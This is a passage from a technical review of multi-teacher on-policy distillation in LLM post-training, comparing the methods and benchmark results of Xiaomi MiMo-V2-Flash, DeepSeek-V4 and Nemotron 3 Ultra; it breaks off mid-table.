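When the ratio falls outside set limits, Xiaomi sets w_t to zero, which removes the token from the update. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026), which describes a Korean model with a similar pipeline, gives limits of 0.5 and 5. A token with a probability of 0.04 in training and 0.10 in writing has a ratio of 0.4, so Motif would discard it. Xiaomi also reduces the mismatch itself by recording which subnetworks handled each token during writing and using the same ones in training. As another safeguard, Ma and colleagues limit the teacher signal to between −5 and +5. The signal reaches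 a limit when the two models' probabilities for a token differ by a factor of about 150.

The outcome score is usually the GRPO score for the whole answer, and α sets its influence. In the failed attempt at 8 − 2 × 3, the teacher signal was −3.40 for "subtract" and +0.01 for the wrong result, "18". Every token had a GRPO score of −0.58. With α set to 1 for illustration, the totals become −3.98 and −0.57. This penalises the wrong result, but also every harmless word in the answer. The outcome score can also stop a student from getting stuck in a loop. If a repeated token has a teacher signal of +0.17 and the answer fails, the total is −0.41, so training discourages the repetition instead of reinforcing it.

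### What MiMo-V2-Flash gained and lost

Xiaomi tested the student before and after distillation and compared it with the best teacher for each test.

| Test | Before | Best teacher | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9, reinforcement learning | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6, reinforcement learning | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6, reinforcement learning | 83.2 |
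| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 67.8 | 74.2, reinforcement learning | 73.4 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service with tools) | 75.9 | 79.6, reinforcement learning | 80.3 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 92.7 | 95.0, reinforcement learning | 95.3 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 42.5 | 51.7, fine-tuning | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 84.7 | 84.7, student itself | 84.9 |
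| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 84.9 | 84.9, student itself | 84.3 |
| HLE without tools (expert questions) | 21.2 | 21.2, student itself | 22.1 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 50.0 | 50.0, student itself | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1, student itself | 86.2 |

On tests where the best teacher was trained with reinforcement learning, the student nearly matched or slightly exceeded it. The smallest share of the initial gap that distillation closed on these tests was 88 per cent, on SWE-Bench Verified. The student's leads over its teachers are small. A lead of 0.2 points on AIME means little, because one problem is worth 3.3 points. Distillation from the best teacher may not explain all of the student's gains, because Xiaomi's default loss also includes outcome rewards and specialists from other domains may have helped.

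BrowseComp is the clear failure, with a recovery rate of only 32 per cent. Its teacher was the only one in the table that came from fine-tuning. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B with five domains. The student recovered the skill of a finance teacher trained by reinforcement learning but struggled with tool-use and medical teachers trained by fine-tuning. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning reinforces answers the model can already write, while fine-tuning can teach it to write text it would rarely have produced. If the student never begins the kind of search its teacher would do, the teacher has no chance to reward it. One test in MiMo and one small model can't establish this, and web research may be harder to transfer for other reasons.

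The creative writing score fell by 3.9 points, even though the best available teacher for it was the student's own starting checkpoint. Training in the other domains probably caused the drop, and any pull back towards the starting checkpoint was too weak to prevent it. The score for chat on hard prompts rose by 4.1 points, so not all open-ended writing got worse.

The June 2026 paper by Ma and colleagues includes only tests whose teachers came from reinforcement learning, which leaves out both of the large losses. It lists six of the original twelve tests and adds IFBench, a test of instruction following, on which the student rose from 55.4 to 66.7, compared with the teacher's 68.9. Ma and colleagues' conference abstract still refers to twelve benchmarks. Leaving out the other tests suits a paper about reinforcement-learning teachers, but it makes the method look more reliable than the full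 table does.

### Comparison with other ways of combining skills

The MiMo results don't show whether a simpler method would have done as well. Ma and colleagues tested that question on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. They fine-tuned the base model, trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, and then combined the skills in six ways, all from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. The table gives the recovery rate in each domain, calculated from their scores.

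| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Task arithmetic | 72% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on specialists' answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Sequential reinforcement learning | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Plain weight averaging | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |

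Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers did best in instruction following and second worst in software engineering. This fits the theory of compounding errors, because a software task could take up to 50 rounds of commands and responses. Sequential training covered instruction following, then mathematics, then software, and mathematics performance declined during the software stage.

The lead over mixed reinforcement learning is less certain than it looks. Nearly two thirds of it comes from SWE-bench Verified, where the scores were 50.4 and 48.8 per cent, a difference of eight tasks out of 500. Each model attempted each task only once. In mathematics, where the team averaged results over 32 attempts per problem, the two methods scored 58.4 and 58.2.

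Total compute was not matched either. The three specialists trained on about 500,000 rollouts in total, roughly as many as the mixed run, and distillation required more. Ma and colleagues say that distillation levelled off in software engineering after about 30,000 rollouts from that domain. Software made up 30 per cent of each batch, which implies about 100,000 distillation rollouts across all domains. Specialist training and distillation together therefore used about a fifth more rollouts than the mixed run. The estimate is rough because rollouts vary so much in length. When Ma and colleagues call the method more sample-efficient, they count only the distillation stage, not the training of the teachers.

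The stronger argument for the method is that teams can train specialists at the same time, and a failed run in one domain doesn't force the others to restart. The experiment suggests that a developer can train specialists separately without losing quality compared with a joint run. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* also proposes repeating the cycle, with the distilled student as the starting point for new specialists.

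These benefits depend on the specialists sharing an ancestor with the student. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model. The student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 54.5 to 51.6, whereas training with the original specialist had raised it to 65.3. At the start of training, the average reverse KL per token was about 0.19 with the larger teacher and 0.04 with the specialist.

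Task arithmetic did well for a method that needs no further training once the specialists are trained, so some researchers now use it as a first step. *Beyond Policy Discrepancy* (2026) merges the specialists' weights and then distils from the same specialists into the merged model. *No Pain, More Gain* also starts from a merged model, partly to cope with fine-tuned teachers, and finds that this makes distillation more effective. It warns that a merged model's initial score does not reliably predict how well it will learn.

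### Whether outcome rewards belong in the loss

Xiaomi includes outcome rewards by default, but it plots training with and without them only for AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. Ma and colleagues leave these rewards out of their loss. Motif Technologies turned off all grading when it distilled seven teachers into a 314-billion-parameter model.

Another Korean company, Upstage, made the same choice for a 250-billion-parameter model with twelve specialists. According to its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the specialists' probabilities already reflect the rewards they were trained on, so adding the rewards again is "largely redundant". Leaving the rewards out also saves a good deal of computing, because GRPO has to compare several answers to the same prompt, while the teacher signal needs only one. If GRPO would use eight answers per prompt, distillation alone can cover eight times as many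 prompts with the same number of rollouts. The developer also has no α to tune, and the student can't exploit a faulty grader.

Leaving outcome rewards out of distillation saves the most where grading takes the most compute. For example, Motif's specialist in office work produced spreadsheets, slides and reports, and a language-model judge compared each one with a reference document twice, swapping their order to reduce bias. Distillation without outcome rewards doesn't need that judge.

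The argument that outcome rewards are redundant is weaker when the teacher has never had reinforcement learning. Motif's software-engineering teacher, for example, came from fine-tuning, though only on solutions that passed the tests. The argument also depends on the teacher's probabilities being a good guide on the student's text, and the repetitive loops in the previous section show that they may not be. Upstage reports stable training without outcome rewards, and Ma and colleagues reached an average recovery rate of 94 per cent without them, but neither result shows what the rewards would have added. They seem easiest to omit when the specialists are closely related to the student and the developer only wants to match them. There is more reason to keep them when the teacher was fine-tuned and the domain has checkable answers, as web research does.

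Upstage acknowledges one cost, which is that a student trained only to match its teachers gives up the chance to surpass them.

### How a student can exceed its teachers

If the rewards are already implicit in a specialist's probabilities, a developer can also amplify them there. Yang, Liu and colleagues worked out how in February 2026, in *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026). Their derivation starts from the usual form of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model R, which maximises

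average reward − β × (reverse KL of the student from R)

On-policy distillation maximises the average of ln P − ln Q over the student's answers. Adding and subtracting ln R changes nothing:

ln P − ln Q = (ln P − ln R) − (ln Q − ln R)

The average of the second bracket is the reverse KL of the student from R. Distillation is therefore reinforcement learning with ln(P/R) as the reward and β equal to 1. Any model can serve as R because it cancels out. Yang and colleagues then multiply the reward by a factor λ:

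λ × average of ln(P/R) − (reverse KL of the student from R)

Now R no longer cancels, and the choice matters. For specialists with a shared ancestor, R is that ancestor, which is also the student's starting checkpoint, so ln(P/R) measures what the specialist's own training changed. *D²-OPD* (2026) gives the student that maximises the new objective as

Q(y) proportional to R(y) × ( P(y) / R(y) )^λ

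Suppose the starting model chooses the right step in a proof 50 per cent of the time and the specialist chooses it 80 per cent of the time. The student's target is 67 per cent when λ is 0.5, 80 per cent when λ is 1, and 85 per cent when λ is 1.25. Yang and colleagues call values above 1 reward extrapolation, because the student goes further than the specialist in the direction the specialist moved from the starting model.

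In training, the change adds one term to the teacher signal. *ErrOPD* (2026) writes it as

A_t = [ ln P(y_t) − ln Q(y_t) ] + (λ − 1) × [ ln P(y_t) − ln R(y_t) ]

(Yang and colleagues write both brackets with the opposite sign, as for a loss.) Once the student also chooses the right step 80 per cent of the time, the first bracket is zero and ordinary distillation stops. With λ at 1.25, the extra term is still +0.12 for the right step and −0.23 for the wrong one, so the student keeps improving.

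The reason to expect this to work comes from an idealised case. If a specialist were the exact optimum of reinforcement learning with penalty β, ln(P/R) would equal the true reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. Extrapolating with λ at 1.25 would then give the model that the same training would have produced with a penalty a fifth smaller. The real specialists were not such optima, because Yang and colleagues trained them with no penalty and for a fixed number of steps. Extrapolating still pushes the student further in the same direction, but that direction isn't guaranteed to remain a good one.

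To test the idea, they trained two copies of Qwen3-4B with GRPO, one for 500 steps on mathematics and one for 300 steps on code, and distilled both into the original model. The scores are averages over four mathematics and three code benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student at the start | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Specialist in that domain | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Fine-tuning on specialists' answers | 44.3 | 60.8 |
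| Weight extrapolation | 45.0 | 62.6 |
| Ordinary distillation (λ = 1) | 46.4 | 60.6 |
| Reward extrapolation (λ = 1.25) | 47.7 | 62.0 |

Only reward extrapolation beat the relevant specialist on all seven benchmarks. Weight extrapolation, which averages the specialists' weights and then moves the result further from the starting model, did better on code but worse on mathematics.

Yang and colleagues also considered whether the specialists had too little training. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics specialist's score from 46.0 to 46.9, while 50 steps of extrapolated distillation from the original specialist alone produced a student that scored 48.0. They conclude that undertraining does not explain the gain. However, mathematics specialists trained for 1,200 steps in their appendix reached 51.9. The earlier specialist therefore still had much room to improve,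 and extrapolation may have supplied some of that improvement with little training. With the longer-trained specialists as teachers, the multi-teacher student's lead in mathematics shrank from 1.7 points to 0.6, though its lead in code grew from 0.8 to 1.3. In these experiments, students exceeded well-trained teachers by about a point on average.

Extrapolation also amplifies a specialist's bad habits. Suppose a specialist's training raised its probability of starting a sentence with "Wait" from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The formula sets the student's target at 12 per cent when λ is 1.25 and 28 per cent when λ is 1.5. Yang and colleagues found that a λ of 1.5 could make training unstable and lower scores, and they suspect the student was exploiting tokens with unusually large ratios between P and R. Answers also grew longer as λ increased.

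Later work such as *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) has kept 1.25 as the standard value. But Liu, Lu and Zhu (2026) report in *REOPD* that the best value varies between domains, which complicates training a student with several teachers. Their method adjusts the extra term for each token according to how much the student and teacher disagree, and sets the term's overall strength separately for each batch.

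## DeepSeek-V4: comparing whole probability distributions instead of single tokens

In Xiaomi's method, the specialist supplies one number per position, the log probability of the token the student wrote. The specialist has to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary to get that number, but training ignores the rest. DeepSeek (2026) used all of these probabilities to train DeepSeek-V4, a pair of mixture-of-experts models called V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and V4-Flash (284 billion). This gives the student more exact feedback, but the developer has to store and move far more data.

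### More than ten teachers in place of mixed reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-V4's post-training largely follows that of its predecessor, V3.2. The one major change is that DeepSeek entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation.

DeepSeek trained each specialist with supervised fine-tuning on data from its domain, then with GRPO using rewards for that domain. The domains include mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Because V4 offers users three levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, using different length penalties and context limits. On tasks that a program can't check, the model in training graded its own answers against a rubric. More than ten of these specialists then taught a single student.

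The objective is a weighted sum, with Q for the student and P_1 to P_N for the specialists:

loss = w_1 × KL(Q ‖ P_1) + … + w_N × KL(Q ‖ P_N)

Each term is a reverse KL computed on the student's own answers and weighted by the specialist's importance. According to DeepSeek, the student learns from the specialist relevant to the task, such as the mathematics specialist on a mathematics problem.

The formula alone would not have that effect. If every specialist scored every answer with fixed weights, the ideal student would be a weighted geometric mean of all their distributions. Suppose the mathematics specialist chooses the right step in a proof 90 per cent of the time and the coding specialist 50 per cent. With equal weights, the student's target would be 75 per cent, so the coding specialist would make the student worse at mathematics. The selection must therefore come from how samples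 are routed to teachers. DeepSeek doesn't state a routing rule, but it sorts training samples by teacher, which implies that each sample has one teacher, as in Xiaomi's pipeline. The weights would then set how much each domain counts.

### Three ways to measure the gap at one position

A developer can compute the reverse KL at a position exactly, estimate it from one token, or restrict it to a short list of likely tokens:

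full vocabulary: sum over every token v of Q(v) × ln( Q(v) / P(v) )

sampled token: ln( Q(y) / P(y) ), where y is the token the student wrote

top k: sum over the k tokens in a list S of Q_S(v) × ln( Q_S(v) / P_S(v) )

In the last formula, Q_S and P_S are the two models' probabilities rescaled to sum to one over the list. The list may contain the teacher's most likely tokens, the student's, or those that both rank highly. The sampled-token value is the teacher signal with its sign reversed.

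In the earlier proof example, the teacher gives "so", "hence" and "banana" probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and Student A gives them 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The table shows the value each method produces, depending on which token the student writes. The list contains the teacher's top two tokens, "so" and "hence", and the last row shows a repair explained below.

| Method | "so" (40%) | "hence" (30%) | "banana" (30%) | Average |
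|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Sampled token | −0.41 | −0.26 | 3.40 | 0.78 |
| Top two | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Top two plus sampled tail | −0.24 | −0.24 | 3.16 | 0.78 |

The sampled-token estimate is right on average but never close on a single draw. As *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) points out, single estimates can even be negative, although the KL itself can't. Their variance is the average squared distance from the true value:

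variance = sum over v of Q(v) × [ ln( Q(v) / P(v) ) − KL ]²

For Student A this is 2.95, a standard deviation of 1.7, more than twice the quantity being estimated.

The updates are just as uneven. When the student writes "banana", the sampled-token update lowers the logit of "banana" by 2.38 (before multiplying by the learning rate) and raises those of "so" and "hence" by 1.36 and 1.02. When the student writes "so", the sampled-token update lowers the logit of "banana" by only 0.12. The full-vocabulary update lowers it by 0.79 every time, which is the average of the sampled-token updates. The increases of 1.36 and 1.02 are proportional to the student's own probabilities for "so" and "hence", so they don't reflect which of the two the teacher prefers. Zhang describes this weakness as suppressing a token without specifying a replacement.

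The top-two method has no sampling noise here, but it gives the wrong answer. Student A's preferences between "so" and "hence" nearly match the teacher's, so the rescaled distributions almost agree and the loss is close to zero, even if the student keeps writing "banana" three times out of ten. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) proves the general case. When the teacher chooses the list, the rescaled loss depends only on the ratios between the listed tokens' probabilities, so it does not constrain the total probability outside the list.

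Leaving out the rescaling doesn't help. Each term Q × ln(Q/P) is smallest when Q is about 37 per cent of P, so a student could lower the loss by moving most of its probability to tokens outside the list.

The example exaggerates the problem, because real lists are longer and the missing tokens usually have little probability. Khanbayov and Kurban trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from an 8-billion-parameter one with a list of 256 tokens. The teacher put 2.2 per cent of its probability outside the list. After training, the student put 7.8 per cent there with the truncated loss and 4.7 per cent with the full loss. These runs used fixed text, and truncation had a smaller practical effect than choosing a different pair of models. A list of the student's own top tokens should be safer for on-policy distillation, because it would include any wrong token to which the student gives high probability.

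Two fixes keep the short list. One adds up all the remaining probability and treats it as a single extra token, as in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026). This again trains the student to match the teacher's total probability outside the list, but not how that total is divided among tokens. The resulting estimate can therefore be too low but never too high, as *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) proves.

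Meng, Gan and colleagues (2026) propose the other repair in *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation*. Their method computes the contribution of the listed tokens exactly, without rescaling, and adds the sampled-token term whenever the student writes a token outside the list. In the table, "so" and "hence" together contribute −0.24, and "banana" adds 3.40 in the 30 per cent of cases where the student writes it. The average is again 0.78. The noise is only slightly lower than with the sampled token alone, because nearly all of it comes from "banana". If the list contained "banana", most of the noise would disappear.

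None of these methods credits a token for gaps at later tokens, so even the full-vocabulary loss has the same bias over whole answers as Thinking Machines Lab's token-level update. The student's answers are also random samples, so updates still vary from batch to batch.

### Making the full vocabulary affordable

DeepSeek chose the full vocabulary because, it argues, the sampled-token estimate makes the gradient noisy and often makes training unstable. Using the full vocabulary adds relatively little computation, because the teacher has to compute every logit in either case, and running its many layers takes far more work than computing the loss. Meng and colleagues put the full-vocabulary method at about 150,000 times the computation of the sampled-token method, but they count only the terms in the loss, one for each token in Qwen3's vocabulary. The harder problem is storing and moving the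 teachers' outputs and the teachers themselves.

Ten teachers the size of V4-Pro would have 16 trillion parameters in total. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the precision DeepSeek uses for most of the model's weights, they would fill 8 terabytes. DeepSeek therefore keeps the teachers in central storage and loads each one, split across many GPUs, only when it has answers to score. DeepSeek says this works for a practically unlimited number of teachers.

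The second measure avoids storing the probabilities. A language model's last step multiplies a list of numbers, the last-layer hidden state, by a fixed matrix called the prediction head to produce the logits. For each token, V4-Pro's hidden state has 7,168 numbers, while there are about 128,000 logits, one for each vocabulary entry. DeepSeek stores only the hidden states and recomputes the logits during training with the teacher's prediction head. At two bytes per number, a 100,000-token answer takes up 1.4 gigabytes instead of 25.6. This adds roughly 2 per cent to the computation of a forward pass through V4-Pro.

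The saving depends on the model's width and vocabulary. Upstage used the same technique for Solar Open 2.

| Model | Hidden state | Vocabulary | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | about 128,000 | 18 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | about 128,000 | 31 times |
| Solar Open 2 | 4,096 | 196,608 | 48 times |

Unlike a top-k list, the hidden state preserves the teacher's whole distribution, apart from rounding errors. Khanbayov and Kurban show that a list must contain one more token than the hidden state has numbers to determine that distribution, which for V4-Pro would mean 7,169 tokens. The lists they found in published work were 14 to 500 times too short. A list needs about six bytes per token, four to identify it and two for its probability, so V4-Pro's hidden state takes only as much space as a list of about 2,400 tokens, though a list of 16 is about 150 times smaller.

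Third, DeepSeek sorts each batch by teacher, so that it loads each prediction head once and never holds more than one in GPU memory. A head for V4-Pro takes about 1.8 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so keeping ten in GPU memory would take 18 gigabytes. The next head and its hidden states load in the background while the GPU works, and a specialised program computes the KL without using much extra memory.

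Upstage solved the same problems slightly differently. It keeps all twelve teachers in ordinary memory and moves one at a time onto dedicated GPUs, so that scoring doesn't hold up the student's training. The full table of logits would take about 26 gigabytes for each small batch, so Upstage rebuilds the logits for 1,024 tokens at a time. Each answer still goes to only one teacher, so adding teachers doesn't increase their total computation.

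Other developers have since adopted the technique. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sending hidden states to the training program, and *InfiX-V1* (2026) keeps them in shared storage so that the teachers' GPUs can be freed before the student trains. The training system in *LoongSage* (2026) ran full-vocabulary distillation with several teachers and a 30-billion-parameter student on a single server with eight GPUs, using about 17 gigabytes more memory per GPU than ordinary reinforcement learning. The method requires the teacher's weights, which a developer has for its own specialists but not for a competitor's model behind an API.

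### Evidence that the extra probabilities help

DeepSeek's account of post-training includes no ablation, so it claims a benefit from using the full vocabulary without demonstrating it. It doesn't compare the estimators with each other, the student with its teachers, or distillation with the mixed reinforcement learning it replaced. V4-Pro's benchmark scores don't isolate this benefit, because the model also differs from V3.2 in size, architecture and training data.

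Alibaba's *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) compares using only the sampled token with using a top-k list. OvisOCR3, a 0.8-billion-parameter model that reads text, tables and figures in images of documents, learned from five teachers of 4 billion parameters each. The top-k version did better overall, especially at converting whole pages and at general text recognition. Alibaba suggests that a small student benefits from learning how the teacher ranks several candidates. However, the report gives no scores for the comparison, and the two versions differed in more than the number of tokens. The sampled-token version used a policy-gradient loss with clipped updates, while the top-k version matched the rescaled distributions directly and capped the loss at each position.

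Meng and colleagues distilled an 8-billion-parameter teacher, trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, into two smaller Qwen3 students, using lists of each student's top 16 tokens. They report scores averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 4-billion student | 1.7-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 21.8 | 17.7 |
| Sampled token | 40.7 | 24.2 |
| Top 16 | 40.7 | 24.8 |
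| Top 16 plus sampled tail | 45.1 | 28.9 |
| Teacher | 47.7 | 47.7 |

The second and fourth rows are the most useful for judging DeepSeek's argument. Both methods give the same update on average, so the gain of more than 4 points should come from lower noise. The top-16 method also has little noise, but its bias seems to cancel the advantage. Using the full vocabulary avoids both noise and bias at a given position, so it should do at least as well as the corrected list. Meng and colleagues left it out as too computationally demanding, although they had an eight-GPU server and smaller students than the one in *LoongSage*. A gain of this size also doesn't require better estimates, since Gan and colleagues' outcome filter gave a slightly larger one using the same sampled-token score.

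*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test with several teachers. They trained five specialists from a 30-billion-parameter model that handles text and images, then combined their skills in one student. Methods that compared distributions beat using only the sampled token, and the full-vocabulary reverse KL did as well as or better than every alternative they tried. But the student's starting point mattered far more than any choice of divergence. After 50 updates with the full-vocabulary loss, a student that began as the original model averaged 66.5 across the five domains, while one that began as an average of the specialists' weights reached 69.8.

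Some evidence favours the sampled-token estimate, which takes less computation. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) repeated its main experiments with sampled tokens in place of the full vocabulary and found the same patterns. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) recommends the sampled token over top-k lists, partly because the lists are biased and can pass on backdoors. Motif Technologies had software that could compare full distributions when it trained Motif 3, but used only the probability of the sampled token. It reports no comparison of the two methods, so its choice is little evidence that either is better, but Motif 3's competitive scores show that the sampled token can work at scale.

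Batch size may explain part of the difference. Each Motif update used 512 answers of up to about 164,000 tokens. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, one update would combine about 5 million sampled signals, and much of the noise would cancel out. Meng and colleagues used 256 answers of at most 8,192 tokens. Developers can also limit the noise directly by capping the teacher signal, as Ma and colleagues do, but the cap introduces some bias.

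## Nemotron 3 Ultra: how much of each teacher's skill the student acquires

DeepSeek published no scores for V4's teachers, so outsiders can't tell how much of their skill V4 acquired. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026) compares student and teacher on eleven tests. The student is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token. It overtook its teacher at command-line work but closed only a sixth of the gap on difficult expert questions.

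### More than ten teachers with different histories

NVIDIA kept the mixed reinforcement learning stage that DeepSeek dropped, and added distillation after it. The mixed stage covers so many domains that each contributes only a few examples to a batch, which dilutes the training signal for that domain. The checkpoint from this stage became the student, and more than ten specialist models became its teachers.

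The chat teacher and the teacher for instruction following and factuality came mainly from further reinforcement learning. The software-engineering teacher started from the base model, was fine-tuned on agent data and then practised on real code repositories. The search teacher was fine-tuned on long searches in which the model discards old results when its context fills up. The general reasoning teacher started from the student, trained on 40 billion tokens of solutions, mostly written by DeepSeek-V4 models, and then went through another round of reinforcement learning. Other teachers covered competitive programming, office work, command-line tasks, customer-service tools, structured output and resistance to malicious instructions hidden in tool results.

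For areas without a specialist, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student. As in the other pipelines, each rollout has only one teacher. According to NVIDIA's *Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation (MOPD)*, the documentation for its training software, text returned by tools doesn't count towards the loss. Each distinct teacher runs on its own GPUs, so ten teachers that need one server each add ten servers to the run. DeepSeek avoids this by loading its teachers in turn.

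### The asynchronous training loop

Separate groups of machines write answers, score them and update the student, all at the same time. This keeps the hardware busy, but the version of the student that wrote an answer may be one update older than the version that learns from it. NVIDIA corrects for the delay with three versions of the student: Q_old wrote the answer, Q_ref is a snapshot taken before the update, and Q is the model being updated. With P for the teacher, training maximises

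sum over t of c_t × min( r_t × A_t, clip(r_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_t )

A_t = ln P(y_t) − ln Q_ref(y_t)

c_t = Q_ref(y_t) / Q_old(y_t)

r_t = Q(y_t) / Q_ref(y_t)

Suppose the old version gave a token a probability of 0.20, the snapshot 0.25 and the teacher 0.50. The teacher signal A_t is then +0.69, and c_t, an importance weight like the one in Xiaomi's loss, is 1.25. The clip function keeps r_t between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the token stops contributing to the update once its probability passes 0.30, even though the teacher's probability is 0.50. Tokens with extreme importance weights again contribute nothing.

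Each batch contains 1,024 prompts with one answer each, up to 192,000 tokens long. Using more answers per prompt did not help. Rollouts for long agent tasks take far longer than mathematics answers and slowed the loop, so for most of these tasks the student writes only a single turn that continues an existing history. In office work, that history came from a stronger model's rollouts. Only the text within the turn is on-policy, so the student gets little practice at recovering from its own earlier mistakes.

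NVIDIA also tried matching top-k lists and the full vocabulary, as DeepSeek does. Neither improved results, and both were consistently worse on some agent tests. The company suspects that a teacher's full distribution is unreliable on text the teacher would rarely generate. This doesn't fully explain the result for full-vocabulary reverse KL, because its average update at a given position is the same as the average update from the sampled token alone. The explanation fits better if the trials used truncated lists or forward KL, but the report doesn't specify the direction of the KL.

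### Recovery rates after two rounds

The first round of distillation produced an improved student. NVIDIA then trained additional teachers from that student and ran a second round with the new teachers and those from the first. It measures the result by the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (final student − initial student) / (teacher − initial student)

On GDPVal, a test of professional tasks such as preparing spreadsheets and reports, the student's score rose from 28.9 to 46.7, while its teacher scored 49.5. The student gained 17.8 of the 20.6 points that initially separated it from its teacher, a recovery rate of 86.4 per cent.

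| Test | Initial student | Round 1 | Round 2 | Teacher | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 172.7% |
| Multi-Challenge (long conversations) | 60.3 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 116.7% |
| TauBench Telecom (customer service) | 82.7 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 90.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88.1% |
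| GDPVal (office work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86.4% |
| OmniScience (avoiding false answers) | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 79.6% |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 78.4 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 71.7% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67.0% |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 84.5 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32.0% |
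| HLE without tools (expert questions) | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 16.9% |

Summed over the eleven tests, the student gained 89.1 points in the first round and 13.7 in the second. In the second round, its scores on Terminal Bench and BrowseComp still rose by more than three points each, while its LiveCodeBench score fell by one. No control run continued with the first set of teachers, so the value of branching new teachers remains unclear.

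A recovery rate is also unstable when the teacher's lead is small. One extra point for the student adds 33 percentage points to the rate on Multi-Challenge but only 5 on GDPVal. NVIDIA treats differences of up to one point between reasoning scores as noise. By that standard, the true recovery on LiveCodeBench could be from 12 to 52 per cent, even if the scores of the teacher and the initial student are exact.

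The 172.7 per cent on Terminal Bench means that the student gained 9.5 points when its teacher was only 5.5 points ahead. Much of the student's eventual lead over that teacher was in data-science tasks, and NVIDIA suggests that it learned something useful for them from the office-work teacher. This is plausible, but testing it would require a training run without the office-work teacher.

### Why reasoning skills transferred poorly

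The three lowest rates all come from self-contained reasoning tests, although the reasoning teacher matched or beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro on several benchmarks. NVIDIA attributes the poor transfer to the teacher having learned from a large set of solutions that the student never saw. During distillation, the teacher could score only what the student wrote, and the student rarely wrote anything like those solutions.

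The update towards a teacher's method is much smaller when the student rarely chooses that method. Suppose a teacher uses a certain method for a hard problem half the time. If the student uses it in 10 per cent of attempts, the full-vocabulary update raises its logit by 0.20, before multiplying by the learning rate. If the student uses it once in a thousand attempts, the update is only 0.007, nearly thirty times smaller, even though the models disagree far more. With sampled tokens, a rare attempt that uses the method gets a strong signal of +6.2, but a run with one answer per prompt may never produce such an attempt for a given problem.

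The teacher's feedback on the rest of the student's text can also get worse. *ADWIN* (2026) tracked students' answers token by token and found that at later positions the teacher's distribution was broader, and more of the answers had included at least one token outside the teacher's list of likely choices. The student's earlier text had created contexts that the teacher would seldom produce itself, much as a student trained on its teacher's answers ends up in unfamiliar contexts after its own mistakes.

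*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher's strength and how easy it was to imitate mattered less than whether it gave higher probabilities to the tokens in the student's correct answers than to those in its wrong ones. The earlier experiments with small models also showed that the strongest teacher was not necessarily the best. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that training on a fixed set of the student's own answers worked better than on-policy distillation for the two teacher-student pairs it compared, perhaps because the fixed text could not deteriorate during training.

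Xiaomi's results are also consistent with NVIDIA's account, since MiMo's student matched mathematics teachers that were trained with reinforcement learning. The student may have an additional problem on HLE, which tests specialist knowledge as well as reasoning. If the student doesn't know a fact, having a teacher score its wrong answer is an inefficient way to teach it that fact.

### What the warm-up adds

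The same mismatch affected the agent teachers, several of which had their own fine-tuning data. Distilling them directly gave poor results. NVIDIA therefore added a warm-up, a brief round of fine-tuning on data from the teachers' training, so that the student would start to write the kind of text its teachers could score reliably. NVIDIA compared distillation with and without the warm-up on three tests, and the recovery rates below are calculated from those scores.

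| Test | Without warm-up | With warm-up | Recovery without | Recovery with |
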